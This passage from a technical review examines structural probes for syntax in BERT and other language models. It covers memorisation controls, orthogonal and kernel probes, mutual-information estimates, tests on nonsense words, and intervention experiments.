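which is linear in the entries of BᵀB. This matrix is symmetric, so for BERT-base it has 768 × 769/2 = 295,296 free entries, half as many as a square B. Each pair of words gives one equation, and a 23-word sentence has 253 pairs. Beyond 1,167 sentences of that length, there are more equations than unknowns, and no single B can match every possible assignment of trees.

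The training set far exceeds this limit. It has 950,028 words in fewer than 43,948 sentences, so it must contain at least 9.8 million word pairs, or 33 pairs for each free entry. A probe with 64 rows has 47,136 free parameters, so there are more than 200 pairs for each parameter.

These ratios make the probe look safer than it is. The pairs are not independent, because a tree's edges determine all of its distances, and the training set has only about three edges for each free entry of a full BᵀB. The probe also doesn't need exact distances to score well on UUAS. It needs only the right minimum spanning tree, which many different sets of distances can produce.

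Counting bits avoids both problems. Specifying a random undirected tree for every training sentence takes at least 3.8 million bits, or about 13 bits for every free entry. A full-rank probe is therefore unlikely to memorise the whole training set, though it could memorise part of it, and an experiment would be needed to measure how much.

### Orthogonal probes and random trees

Limisiewicz and Mareček ran such an experiment in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*. They first decomposed B using the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as UDVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and D is diagonal. U is applied last and only rotates or reflects the mapped vectors, so it doesn't change the distances between them. This leaves the rotation Vᵀ, followed by a scaling vector, the diagonal of D, which stretches or shrinks each new coordinate.

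The decomposed probe can represent the same distances as the original. For one task in 768 dimensions, the rotation has 294,528 free parameters and the scaling vector has 768, which add up to the 295,296 above. Training differs because a penalty keeps V close to orthogonal. The paper also says that its loss, unlike the original one, is not convex. But the original loss is convex only in BᵀB, not in B, the matrix that gradient descent adjusts.

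Limisiewicz and Mareček trained both kinds of probe on every layer of BERT-large, using an English treebank of web text. They tested syntactic distance and also the distance between nouns or verbs in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words from general to specific. As a control, they gave each sentence a randomly generated tree. The table shows the rank correlation for the best layer. For the random trees, the correlation is measured on the training sentences, where memorisation would show up.

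| Distances | Ordinary probe | Orthogonal probe | Scaling without rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency trees | 0.843 | 0.842 | 0.513 |
| WordNet | 0.816 | 0.803 | 0.560 |
| Random trees, training sentences | 0.242 | 0.220 | 0.149 |

Neither probe came close to memorising the random trees. The orthogonal probe fitted them slightly less well but was practically as good on syntax, with a UUAS of 82.5 against 82.3.

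*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* objects that a lookup table of words can solve a control task. This objection does not apply here if the random trees are unrelated to the words. The result is a fair estimate of how much the probe memorises under its normal training procedure, but it may understate how much the probe could memorise. Training stopped when the loss on validation sentences no longer improved, and memorising random trees cannot improve that loss.

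The correlation of 0.22 still needs an explanation. Limisiewicz and Mareček suggest that the probes learn general properties of trees, for instance that two neighbours of the same word are two edges apart. Knowing such properties would not be enough to tell which words are close in a particular random tree. The probe may also have memorised some of the trees, or it may have used word order, if the procedure that generated the trees made links between certain positions more likely. When they trained one probe for all the distance and depth tasks, with a shared rotation and separate scaling vectors, it used 70 dimensions for the distance between word positions and 50 of those for the random trees as well. Testing the probe on random trees for new sentences would distinguish memorisation from word order, because only a regularity in the trees could carry over.

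Most entries of the scaling vector shrank to zero during training, which determined the probe's rank. The probe kept 189 of the 1,024 dimensions for syntactic distance and 399 for random trees, which fits the idea that memorising takes more capacity. Adding a penalty on the scaling vector reduced these numbers further.

| Penalty | Syntax: dimensions | Syntax: correlation | Random: dimensions | Random: correlation |
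|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 189 | 0.842 | 399 | 0.222 |
| 0.005 | 76 | 0.835 | 116 | 0.208 |
| 0.05 | 21 | 0.784 | 20 | 0.163 |
| 0.1 | 14 | 0.746 | 13 | 0.155 |

This is close to the curve needed for the Pareto view, with a control at each level of complexity. Reducing the probe from 189 to 76 dimensions had almost no effect on performance, in line with Hewitt and Manning's limit of 64 to 128. The gap between the correlations for syntax trees and random trees stayed at about 0.62 until the last row, where it fell to 0.59. Restricting the probe to very few dimensions therefore lowered both correlations without making the probe more selective.

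The shared rotation also shows which dimensions the probe uses for each property. On layer 16, the probe used 126 dimensions for syntactic distance and 131 for WordNet distance, with no overlap. The mutual information between each property and the vectors does not determine how many dimensions the two properties share. A result like this is a reason to keep a linear probe, even for someone who thinks a parser estimates information better.

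### Estimating mutual information without a parser

Hou and Sachan accept the mutual-information view but do not want to train a parser. They also object that the linear distance probe tests only certain features of a tree, such as distances and depths. This objection is weak for undirected trees, because the distances determine the whole tree. Their own method, Bird's Eye, also ignores the direction and type of each edge. The advantage of Bird's Eye is that it also works for graphs with loops.

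The method first uses an algorithm called DeepWalk to turn each tree into vectors. DeepWalk takes 100 random walks of ten steps from every word along the tree's edges, and trains 128-dimensional vectors so that words that occur near each other on the walks have similar vectors. Each word then has a graph vector z as well as its contextual representation r.

A small neural network g then receives a pair of vectors and returns a number. For any g, the mutual information has a lower bound, which in bits is

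I(R; Z) ≥ E[g(r, z)] − log₂ E′[2^g(r, z)]

The first average is over true pairs, in which both vectors belong to the same word, and the second is over pairs formed by shuffling. Training raises the bound by giving true pairs high numbers and shuffled pairs low ones.

In the earlier example of "near" and "far" pairs of words, a "near" pair with an edge occurs 45% of the time, but would occur 25% of the time if edges and representations were unrelated. The best g returns the logarithm of the ratio of these two frequencies, which is log₂ 1.8 = 0.85 for this combination and for "far" without an edge, and log₂ 0.2 = −2.32 for the other two combinations. The first average is 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32 = 0.531 and the second term is zero, so the bound equals the true mutual information of 0.531 bits.

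Hou and Sachan report a ratio because raw mutual information estimates are hard to compare across different kinds of graph. The numerator is the estimate for the network's vectors minus the estimate for random vectors. The denominator is the estimate for the graph vectors paired with themselves, minus the same random-vector estimate. BERT scored high on syntax trees and lower on AMR, a graph notation for meaning. BERT-large's syntax score fell in the upper layers, and two kinds of fixed word vectors scored below BERT on syntax.

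A continuous vector has infinite mutual information with itself, so the ratio's denominator uses a copy with a little noise added. For a normally distributed number with variance 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 leaves 3.3 bits, and a standard deviation of 0.01 leaves 6.6 bits. With perfect estimates, adding less noise would therefore lower every network's score, so the ratio is not a percentage of the information in a tree.

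The estimate also covers less than a whole tree, because the network g scores one word at a time and so relates a word's vector to that word's place in the graph. Each training step uses one sentence, so the shuffled pairs apparently come from the same sentence. If so, the estimate cannot exceed log₂ n bits for a sentence of n words, or about 4.5 bits for 23 words. An undirected tree over 23 words can carry up to 95 bits.

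Hou and Sachan take the estimate from the training loss, without a separate test set, because they regard their network as simple and are not trying to predict anything. But the bound holds for averages over all text, and the estimate from a network that overfits its sample can exceed it. Their checks reduce this worry. With random vectors, the estimate was less than a thousandth of the maximum, so the network did not memorise arbitrary pairs. As they mixed more noise into the graph vectors, the estimate for syntax fell steadily, from 92% of the maximum at 10% noise to 39% at 50% and 2% at 90%.

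Hou and Sachan also checked that the graph vectors preserve the tree by training classifiers to tell which pairs of words share an edge. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1, a linear classifier scored 0.56 and a network with two hidden layers scored 0.96. They see the linear classifier's failure as evidence that researchers have no principled way to choose a probe's complexity. But this classifier adds up separate contributions from the two words and cannot compare them, much as the linear reader of the scrambled label could not compare two bits. The linear distance probe subtracts one vector from the other and squares the result, so we don't yet know whether it would succeed on these graph vectors.

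Bird's Eye still depends on the choice of probe family. If BERT gives every word in every sentence a unique vector, the true mutual information is the same at every layer, so the decline in estimated mutual information in the upper layers must come from the estimator. Hou and Sachan chose a two-layer network as a compromise, noting that deeper networks give tighter bounds but are harder to train. Their scores are therefore closer to V-information for that network than to mutual information.

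A variant called Worm's Eye adds noise to the graph vectors of words in one type of relation and measures how much of the estimate is lost. Of five relations with similar frequencies, the verb-subject link contributed least on BERT-base's last layer, and links to prepositions and their objects contributed more. Vigneaux and colleagues likewise found that the linear distance probe recovered the objects of verbs and prepositions more easily than subjects. They attribute most of the variation between relations to the distance between the two words and to how varied the head words are. The pattern was absent from a version of RoBERTa trained on sentences with shuffled words, so it depends on something the other models learned from word order.

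## Whether other probes find more syntax than the linear distance probe

A probe can score below 100 UUAS because the network's vectors do not contain the whole tree, because a linear map cannot recover all of the tree they do contain, or because training produced a poor map. Researchers have tried to separate these causes by changing the probe's loss or distance function while keeping the network fixed.

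### The same map with a parser's loss

Hall Maudslay and colleagues kept the matrix B and replaced only the loss. For each sentence, their perceptron probe, which takes its name from an older way of training parsers, minimises

(total predicted length of the true tree) − (total predicted length of the minimum spanning tree)

The loss is zero when no other tree is shorter than the true one. In the first example of "The old cat slept", the true edges have predicted distances of 1.2, 0.8 and 1.1, which total 3.1. The edges of the predicted chain total 2.8, so the loss is 0.3. Raising the distance between "The" and "old" from 0.9 to 1.3 would reduce the loss to zero, even though the true distance is 2. The original loss would still penalise the remaining error of 0.7.

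Hall Maudslay and colleagues trained both probes on the last layer of multilingual BERT in nine languages. They used at most 12,000 sentences per language from Universal Dependencies (UD), a collection of treebanks that share one annotation scheme. The perceptron probe had the higher UUAS in seven of the nine languages and led by 11.1 points in English. The distance probe had the higher DSpr in all nine.

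The perceptron probe only has to separate near pairs from far ones, which puts it at a disadvantage on DSpr. To remove this disadvantage, Hall Maudslay and colleagues recomputed each probe's distances by counting edges in its predicted tree. The average difference in DSpr then shrank to 0.0006, in favour of the perceptron probe. The perceptron probe's extra correct edges therefore hardly improved the distances, perhaps because one wrong edge near the middle of a tree changes the distances between many pairs of words.

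A reviewer objected that a loss with the tree built into it can't show whether the trees were already in the vectors. Hall Maudslay and colleagues replied that the distance probe trains on the same trees, only converted into distances. They are right that both probes get the same supervision, but the two losses test different claims. A low distance loss means that the mapped vectors have the geometry of a tree, while a low perceptron loss means only that linked words are close enough for Prim's algorithm to recover most of the tree's edges. Hall Maudslay and colleagues tentatively recommend UUAS over DSpr. UUAS makes sense for measuring how many edges a linear map can recover, but it doesn't test Hewitt and Manning's claim about geometry.

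Both probes choose from the same set of matrices, so expressivity cannot explain the 11.1-point difference. A linear map can find those English edges; the distance probe missed them because its loss also rewards accuracy on distant pairs. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, trained another linear map to pick each word's parent. It generally scored higher than maps trained on distances, although the scores are not strictly comparable because its score also counts punctuation and the direction of each edge.

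### A non-linear distance

White and colleagues changed the distance function instead. They used kernels, functions κ that measure how similar two vectors are. A suitable kernel defines a distance between vectors x and y by

d² = κ(x, x) − 2κ(x, y) + κ(y, y)

If κ is the inner product of the mapped vectors Bhᵢ and Bhⱼ, this is the squared distance of the linear probe, written s below. The radial basis function (RBF) kernel is exp(−s/2σ²), where σ is a constant, and it gives

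d² = 2 − 2 exp(−s/2σ²)

The RBF probe still learns only B, so it has exactly as many parameters as the linear one. White and colleagues compared it with the linear probe and two other kernels in six languages, again on the last layer of multilingual BERT.

| Language | UUAS: linear | UUAS: RBF | UUAS: polynomial | UUAS: sigmoid | DSpr: linear | DSpr: RBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 58.39 | 60.99 | 50.10 | 43.14 | 0.674 | 0.694 |
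| English | 57.96 | 62.77 | 59.67 | 41.62 | 0.738 | 0.721 |
| Finnish | 59.90 | 63.08 | 57.12 | 53.14 | 0.756 | 0.738 |
| Korean | 68.63 | 71.87 | 67.58 | 44.48 | 0.703 | 0.692 |
| Tamil | 48.52 | 56.96 | 54.43 | 44.30 | 0.512 | 0.538 |
| Turkish | 58.87 | 61.67 | 55.29 | 51.77 | 0.678 | 0.684 |

The RBF kernel's gain in UUAS is statistically significant in every language. White and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes at least part of its syntactic knowledge non-linearly. They attribute the gain to the particular form of the RBF kernel, which resembles BERT's attention, because the other kernels gave no consistent improvement.

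Before normalisation, an attention head gives a pair of words the weight exp((Khᵢ)ᵀ(Qhⱼ)/√k), where k is the number of rows in K and Q. If K and Q both equal B and all mapped vectors have length 1, then s = 2 − 2(Bhᵢ)ᵀ(Bhⱼ), and with σ² = √k the RBF kernel equals the attention weight times a constant. White and colleagues suggest that BERT stores syntax in this form so that its heads can attend to syntactically close words. They probed the last layer, which no attention head takes as input, but they expect its vectors to resemble earlier ones because each BERT layer adds to its input instead of replacing it.

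### Why the RBF kernel cannot find new trees

For a fixed B, the RBF distance rises whenever the linear distance rises. In the four-word example, the predicted distances were 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2, 1.9 and 2.3. With σ = 1, the RBF formula turns them into 0.66, 0.72, 0.85, 0.90, 1.23 and 1.37, in the same order. As with taking square roots, the minimum spanning tree, UUAS and DSpr don't change if the order doesn't.

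Deleting the exponential from a trained RBF probe and keeping B thus gives a linear distance probe with the same scores, which for the English vectors would be a UUAS of 62.77 and a DSpr of 0.721. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that BERT encodes syntax non-linearly. No published study appears to make this argument about the kernel probe, although Hall Maudslay and colleagues mention in a proof that the order of the distances is enough to recover a tree.

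The gain must come from how the probe finds B. White and colleagues minimise the absolute difference between predicted and true distances, but the RBF formula never gives a value above 2. For two words that are five edges apart, the error is 5 − d², which equals 3 + (2 − d²). The 3 doesn't depend on B, so training would proceed exactly as if the true distance were 2. The same holds for every pair of unlinked words, so the loss pushes all these pairs apart in the same way. (If White and colleagues trained on d rather than d², the limit is √2 and the argument is the same.) The RBF probe, like the perceptron probe, therefore learns to separate linked words from unlinked ones. White and colleagues come close to this explanation. They say that the RBF probe is less sensitive to distances between far-apart words, which they think may explain why UUAS improves more than DSpr.

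Regularisation may also have contributed. White and colleagues penalised large entries or high rank in BᵀB, and in their abstract they credit the improvement to the RBF kernel "in conjunction with regularization". They describe the baseline as a re-implementation of Hewitt and Manning's probe but do not say whether it used the same penalty. If it did not, some of the gain could come from less overfitting. The largest gain, 8.44 points, was in Tamil, whose treebank has only a few hundred sentences. A linear probe with the same penalty, trained on distances capped at 2, would show whether the kernel accounts for any of the gain.

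The polynomial and sigmoid kernels depend on the lengths of the mapped vectors as well as the distance between them, so they can produce a different tree from the same B. These are the kernels that make the probe more expressive, and they lowered UUAS in ten of the twelve comparisons. The attention argument is also evidence against the conclusion White and colleagues draw from it. If the mapped vectors have length 1 and K and Q are equal, an attention head ranks pairs of words exactly as the linear distance does, so the linear probe suits that head just as well. Real heads have separate K and Q, and the attentional probe recovered more of the tree than a version with one shared matrix.

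Pal and Pawar (2024), in *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More*, could not reproduce the kernel probe because they found its distance formula unclear. They designed another, in which a non-linear function φ transforms each mapped vector before the probe measures the distance:

d = ‖φ(Bhᵢ) − φ(Bhⱼ)‖

For their RBF version they give φ(x) = exp(−‖x‖²/2σ²), which is a single number. If each word became one number, all the words would lie on a line and every predicted tree would be a chain, so they probably applied the exponential to each entry separately. In that case, the argument about order does not apply, and the probe can find trees that a linear probe with the same B cannot.

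On the last layer of BERT, this probe had a UUAS of 69.71, against 66.65 for the linear probe. On BERT-large, the scores were 60.77 and 60.10. Pal and Pawar don't report how much the scores vary between training runs, so the difference on BERT-large could easily be chance. The three-point difference on BERT is the best evidence here for a non-linear component that matters to UUAS, and it needs replication.

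### Testing the probes on nonsense words

Even a perfect UUAS would not show that a probe relies on syntax. A probe could link "dog" to "barked" because the two words often go together, regardless of the sentence's structure. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested this with sentences that have normal grammar but mostly meaningless words, like those in Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky".

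They started from a list of English pseudowords, which look like possible words but have no meaning, and added regular endings such as the plural -s and the -ing of verbs. They then replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in the test sentences of an English UD treebank with pseudowords of the same grammatical form, so each nonsense sentence has the same tree as the original. They trained the distance probe and the perceptron probe on ordinary sentences and tested them on both versions, using the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2.

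With the perceptron probe, the three models lost an average of 15.4 UUAS points on the nonsense sentences. BERT still led the fastText baseline, which combines fixed word vectors with word positions, by 20.4 points. The distance probe was evaluated by DSpr and compared with a baseline that ignores the words and predicts the most common edges for a sentence of that length.

| Model | Lead over the baseline, ordinary sentences | Lead, nonsense sentences |
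|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.078 | 0.037 |
| RoBERTa | 0.074 | 0.017 |

GPT-2 did worse than all the baselines on the nonsense sentences. Its DSpr was 0.580, while linking each word to the next gave 0.584.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell conclude that the probes use clues from meaning, and that researchers should not cite the probes' results as evidence about syntax. They do not conclude that BERT lacks syntactic knowledge, because a probe trained on ordinary sentences may have learned to rely on meaning even where the vectors also contain syntax. A fairer test would also train the probes on nonsense, but Hall Maudslay and Cotterell did not have enough pseudowords to do this. BERT's vectors may also be worse for nonsense, because BERT splits unfamiliar words into fragments and has rarely seen such text. Some of the drop in performance may therefore come from BERT and not the probe.

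The 20-point lead on nonsense sentences is good evidence that BERT's vectors contain more about a sentence's structure than word meanings and positions. The lead could come from learned grammar or from simpler kinds of context, such as which function words are nearby, since words like "the" and "of" remained in place. The loss of 15.4 points matters most for comparisons between networks, because a network that represents word meanings better could get a higher UUAS without representing syntax any better. Vigneaux and colleagues found that the probe does worse on relations with more varied head words, which also suggests that it depends partly on particular words.

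### The choice of annotation scheme

Linguists disagree about some edges, and a probe can only learn the trees that its treebank contains. *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* compares UD with Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD), which more often makes function words heads. For "chased the cat from the room", UD attaches "room" directly to "chased" and "from" to "room", while SUD attaches "from" to "chased" and "room" to "from". "Chased" and "room" are one edge apart in UD and two in SUD, so a probe that fits one scheme perfectly must make errors on the other.

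The experiment covered 13 languages, using multilingual BERT and a separate ELMo model for each language. It combined the distance probe with the depth probe to get directed trees, and measured the share of words assigned the correct parent. The probe averaged 3 points higher with UD than with SUD on BERT's seventh layer, and 4 points higher on a weighted average of all layers. UD's advantage exceeded 10 points in Italian and Japanese on the best layers, but did not appear in Basque, Turkish and, to a lesser extent, Finnish. Cutting all the treebanks to the size of the smallest barely changed the difference between the schemes.

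SUD might be harder to learn in general, so the researchers trained full parsers on both schemes, fine-tuning BERT as they did so. The parsers found the correct parent for 89.9% of words with UD and 89.6% with SUD, which was not a significant difference. This rules out a general difficulty with SUD but not a difficulty specific to the distance probe. Diego-Simón and colleagues found in 2025 that the probe does badly on deeply nested structure, and SUD trees are deeper, with an average height of 5.91 edges against 4.20 for UD. This could explain the probe's preference for UD, and the heights in individual languages are consistent with it. In Japanese, where the preference is strong, the average height is 8.18 for SUD and 4.40 for UD. In Turkish, which has no clear preference, the heights are 3.37 and 3.01. The paper also reports that the strength of the preference correlates with differences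 in tree shape.

A lower score with SUD is therefore weak evidence that BERT organises sentences according to UD. The scores in this section also depend on the scheme, which is one reason not to compare them with the 82.5 on the Penn Treebank. Another is that the 82.5 came from a middle layer of a larger, English-only model.

### Reading the direction and type of an edge

Diego-Simón and colleagues proposed the polar probe in 2024 to recover the direction and type of each edge, which distances omit. It is still a single linear map, but its loss adds an angular term to the distance term. The angular term compares the vectors between linked words for any two edges, and trains the map to make them parallel if the edges have the same relation type, such as subject, and perpendicular if the types differ. The relation type can then be read from the direction of the vector, and the parent from which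 way it points.

Diego-Simón and colleagues tested the polar probe on layer 16 of Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and BERT-large. They measured how reliably the angle between two edges showed whether they were the same type of relation, on a scale where guessing scores 50%. The polar probe averaged 95%, the untransformed vectors 80% and the ordinary distance probe 74%. The polar probe scored 50% on a network with random weights, so it could not have learned the relations by itself. When an edge counted as correct only if its direction and type were also right, the polar probe recovered 70.2% of edges from BERT-large, 62.9% from Llama-2 and 60.6% from Mistral.

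The polar probe's UUAS was about the same as the distance probe's, so it recovered more information about each edge but not more edges. It is no more expressive than the distance probe, because its map has the same form. Like the perceptron probe, it shows that the distance loss does not extract everything a linear map can.

The two terms of the polar probe's loss cannot both reach zero. In "the old grey cat", both adjectives modify "cat" in the same way. If both were exactly one unit from "cat" in the same direction, they would be at the same point, with a distance of 0 instead of 2, and the spanning tree would link them to each other. Coenen and colleagues' squared-distance construction avoids this by giving every edge in a sentence its own direction. The polar probe's map must therefore be a compromise, and its good UUAS suggests that relations of the same type are only roughly parallel.

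### How the tree develops across layers

*Derivational Probing* (2025) uses the distance probe to find where in a network different parts of the tree appear. For each layer, it trains a probe on a weighted average of that layer and all the layers below. It measures UUAS separately for edges attached to the main verb and for edges within smaller phrases, such as the subject. The expected layer is the average layer number, weighted by how much UUAS improves at each layer. If UUAS rises by 10 points at layer 1, 10 at layer 2 and 20 at layer 3, the expected layer is (10 × 1 + 10 × 2 + 20 × 3)/40 = 2.25.

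The study used 50,000 single-clause sentences from Wikipedia. In both sizes of BERT, the edges within phrases had lower expected layers than the main verb's edges, so BERT seems to build the tree from the bottom up. In GPT-2, both kinds of edge appeared at about the same layers. The main verb's edges usually connect words that are farther apart, which the distance probe links less reliably. Some of the delay in BERT may therefore come from the probe, although the same bias did not produce a delay in GPT-2.

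The study also looked at sentences such as "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes", where the verb has to agree with "senators" and not the nearer noun. When BERT-base made an agreement error, such as choosing "avoids", the main verb's edges tended to appear earlier than usual. When BERT-large did, they appeared later. *Derivational Probing* infers that there is a best time to build the main structure. That inference is speculative, because the effect went in opposite directions in the two models and BERT-base made only 16 errors in 1,000 sentences and BERT-large 17.

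### Distinctions that the training trees do not contain

Chen and Chin used the distance probe on 13 recent models to look for structure that UD trees leave out. They compared three kinds of question:

- What did she see him eat?
- What did she expect him to eat?
- What did she think he ate?

In the UD analysis of all three questions, one edge joins the second verb to its subject. But the probe placed "he" and "ate" in the third question closer together than "him" and "eat" in the first, and placed "him" and "eat" farther apart in the second question than in the first. This held in all 13 models at a majority of layers. The differences were typically 0.1 to 0.3, compared with a baseline distance of 2 to 3. Word order cannot explain the shorter distance in the third question, because the subject and verb are adjacent in both the first and the third.

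Chen and Chin base their explanation on Minimalist syntax, Noam Chomsky's theory, which divides sentences into phases. A phase is a unit that becomes mostly closed to further grammatical operations once it is complete. The full clause "he ate" forms its own phase, but "him to eat" does not. To apply the theory to distances between vectors, Chen and Chin must also assume that words in the same phase have more similar representations.

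Equal UD distances do not by themselves show that the probe has found a deeper kind of structure. The probe makes errors, which may vary systematically with word forms. For example, "he ate" combines a subject form with a past-tense verb, as is common in the probe's training data, but "him eat" does not. There is also disagreement about whether "him" in the second question attaches to "expect" or to "eat". If the training treebank attached it to "expect" in similar sentences, UD alone would explain the greater distance between "him" and "eat". But that explanation also predicts that "what" is farther from "him" in the second question than from "he" in the third, and all 13 models showed the opposite.

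To exclude differences in wording, Chen and Chin left the sentence unchanged and replaced only the internal vector of the first verb, for example by putting the vector for "think" into a sentence with "expect". Phase theory predicts that this substitution brings the second verb and its subject closer together and moves "what" and the subject farther apart, and that the reverse substitution has the opposite effects. All four predictions held in 8 of the 13 models. In 11 models, both predictions held for at least one direction of substitution. Chen and Chin have no explanation for the exceptions.

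This is strong evidence that the first verb affects the geometry of the words after it, and that the effect depends on the type of clause the verb takes. The evidence for phases is weaker, because the phase account needs an extra assumption and Chen and Chin call it one possible account. The result also shows that a linear map trained on one set of trees can reveal regularities absent from those trees.

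### Whether models use what the probe reads

A successful probe shows only that information is available. According to *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), evidence that the model uses the information comes from interventions, such as removing it and observing that the model does worse. The paper describes an experiment on a recurrent network in which researchers changed the internal values that a probe read for singular and plural, and the network's verb agreement improved. Chen and Chin also intervened by substituting verb vectors, but they measured the effect on other vectors and leave open whether the substitution affects what the model writes.

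Agarwal, Manning and colleagues tested whether probe scores predict how well a model handles grammar. They trained the distance probe, the orthogonal probe and their head-word probe on 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters. The grammar test was BLiMP, a set of 67,000 sentence pairs, each with one acceptable and one unacceptable sentence. A model passes a pair if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability.

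The distance probe's UUAS explained about 5% of the variation in the models' BLiMP accuracy, which was not statistically significant. The other two probes did no better. Of the 13 grammatical phenomena in BLiMP, only the agreement of words like "herself" with the nouns they refer to had a significant relation with probe scores. Even this may be accidental, because a control probe also correlated strongly with BLiMP accuracy on irregular word forms, although it was trained to recover distances between fixed word vectors, a task that had nothing to do with grammar.

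Agarwal and colleagues also checked whether, in individual sentences from some of the hardest tests, the probe had found the edge that matters for the pair, such as the one between a verb and its subject. The probe's success matched the model's success on only 40% to 60% of the pairs, depending on the model. This is a serious problem for using UUAS to rank models by grammatical ability. It does not show that the models don't use the probed structure, because a model could use it and still fail a pair for other reasons, such as a preference for more common words.

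Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, tested more directly whether BERT uses the syntax a probe finds, by editing BERT's vectors. Their sentences were ambiguous, as in "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling". The missing word is "were" if the woman saw both the boy and the dog, and "was" if "the dog" starts a new clause. They took the vectors from one layer, chose one of the two trees, and used gradient descent to change the vectors, keeping B fixed, until a trained probe predicted that tree as well as possible. They then ran the remaining layers on the edited vectors and compared the probabilities of singular and plural verbs.

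If a probe did its own parsing, the edits could change the probe's parse without affecting BERT's predictions. Tucker and colleagues found that BERT's choice of word appeared to depend on the edited syntax. This supports the view that BERT uses a representation of syntax similar to the distances the probe measures. It is less certain that BERT uses exactly the same subspace as the probe. Ordinary gradient steps through a linear probe change only the part of each vector that B uses, but Tucker and colleagues used Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each entry separately. Their edits could therefore have changed other parts of the vectors too.

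A version of BERT fine-tuned to answer questions did not respond to the edits in the same way. Its test sentences included "The girl saw the boy with the telescope", followed by the question of who had the telescope. The model may not use syntax for this task, or it may have a second copy of the syntactic information that the edits did not reach. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022) investigates this kind of case with a new probe based on dropout.

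Tucker and colleagues also made edits with non-linear distance probes of two and three layers, and these sometimes worked better than the linear probe. This is a better argument for an expressive probe than a higher UUAS would be, because the rest of the network should not respond to structure that exists only in the probe. But the evidence comes from two BERT models and a few hundred short sentences built from templates.
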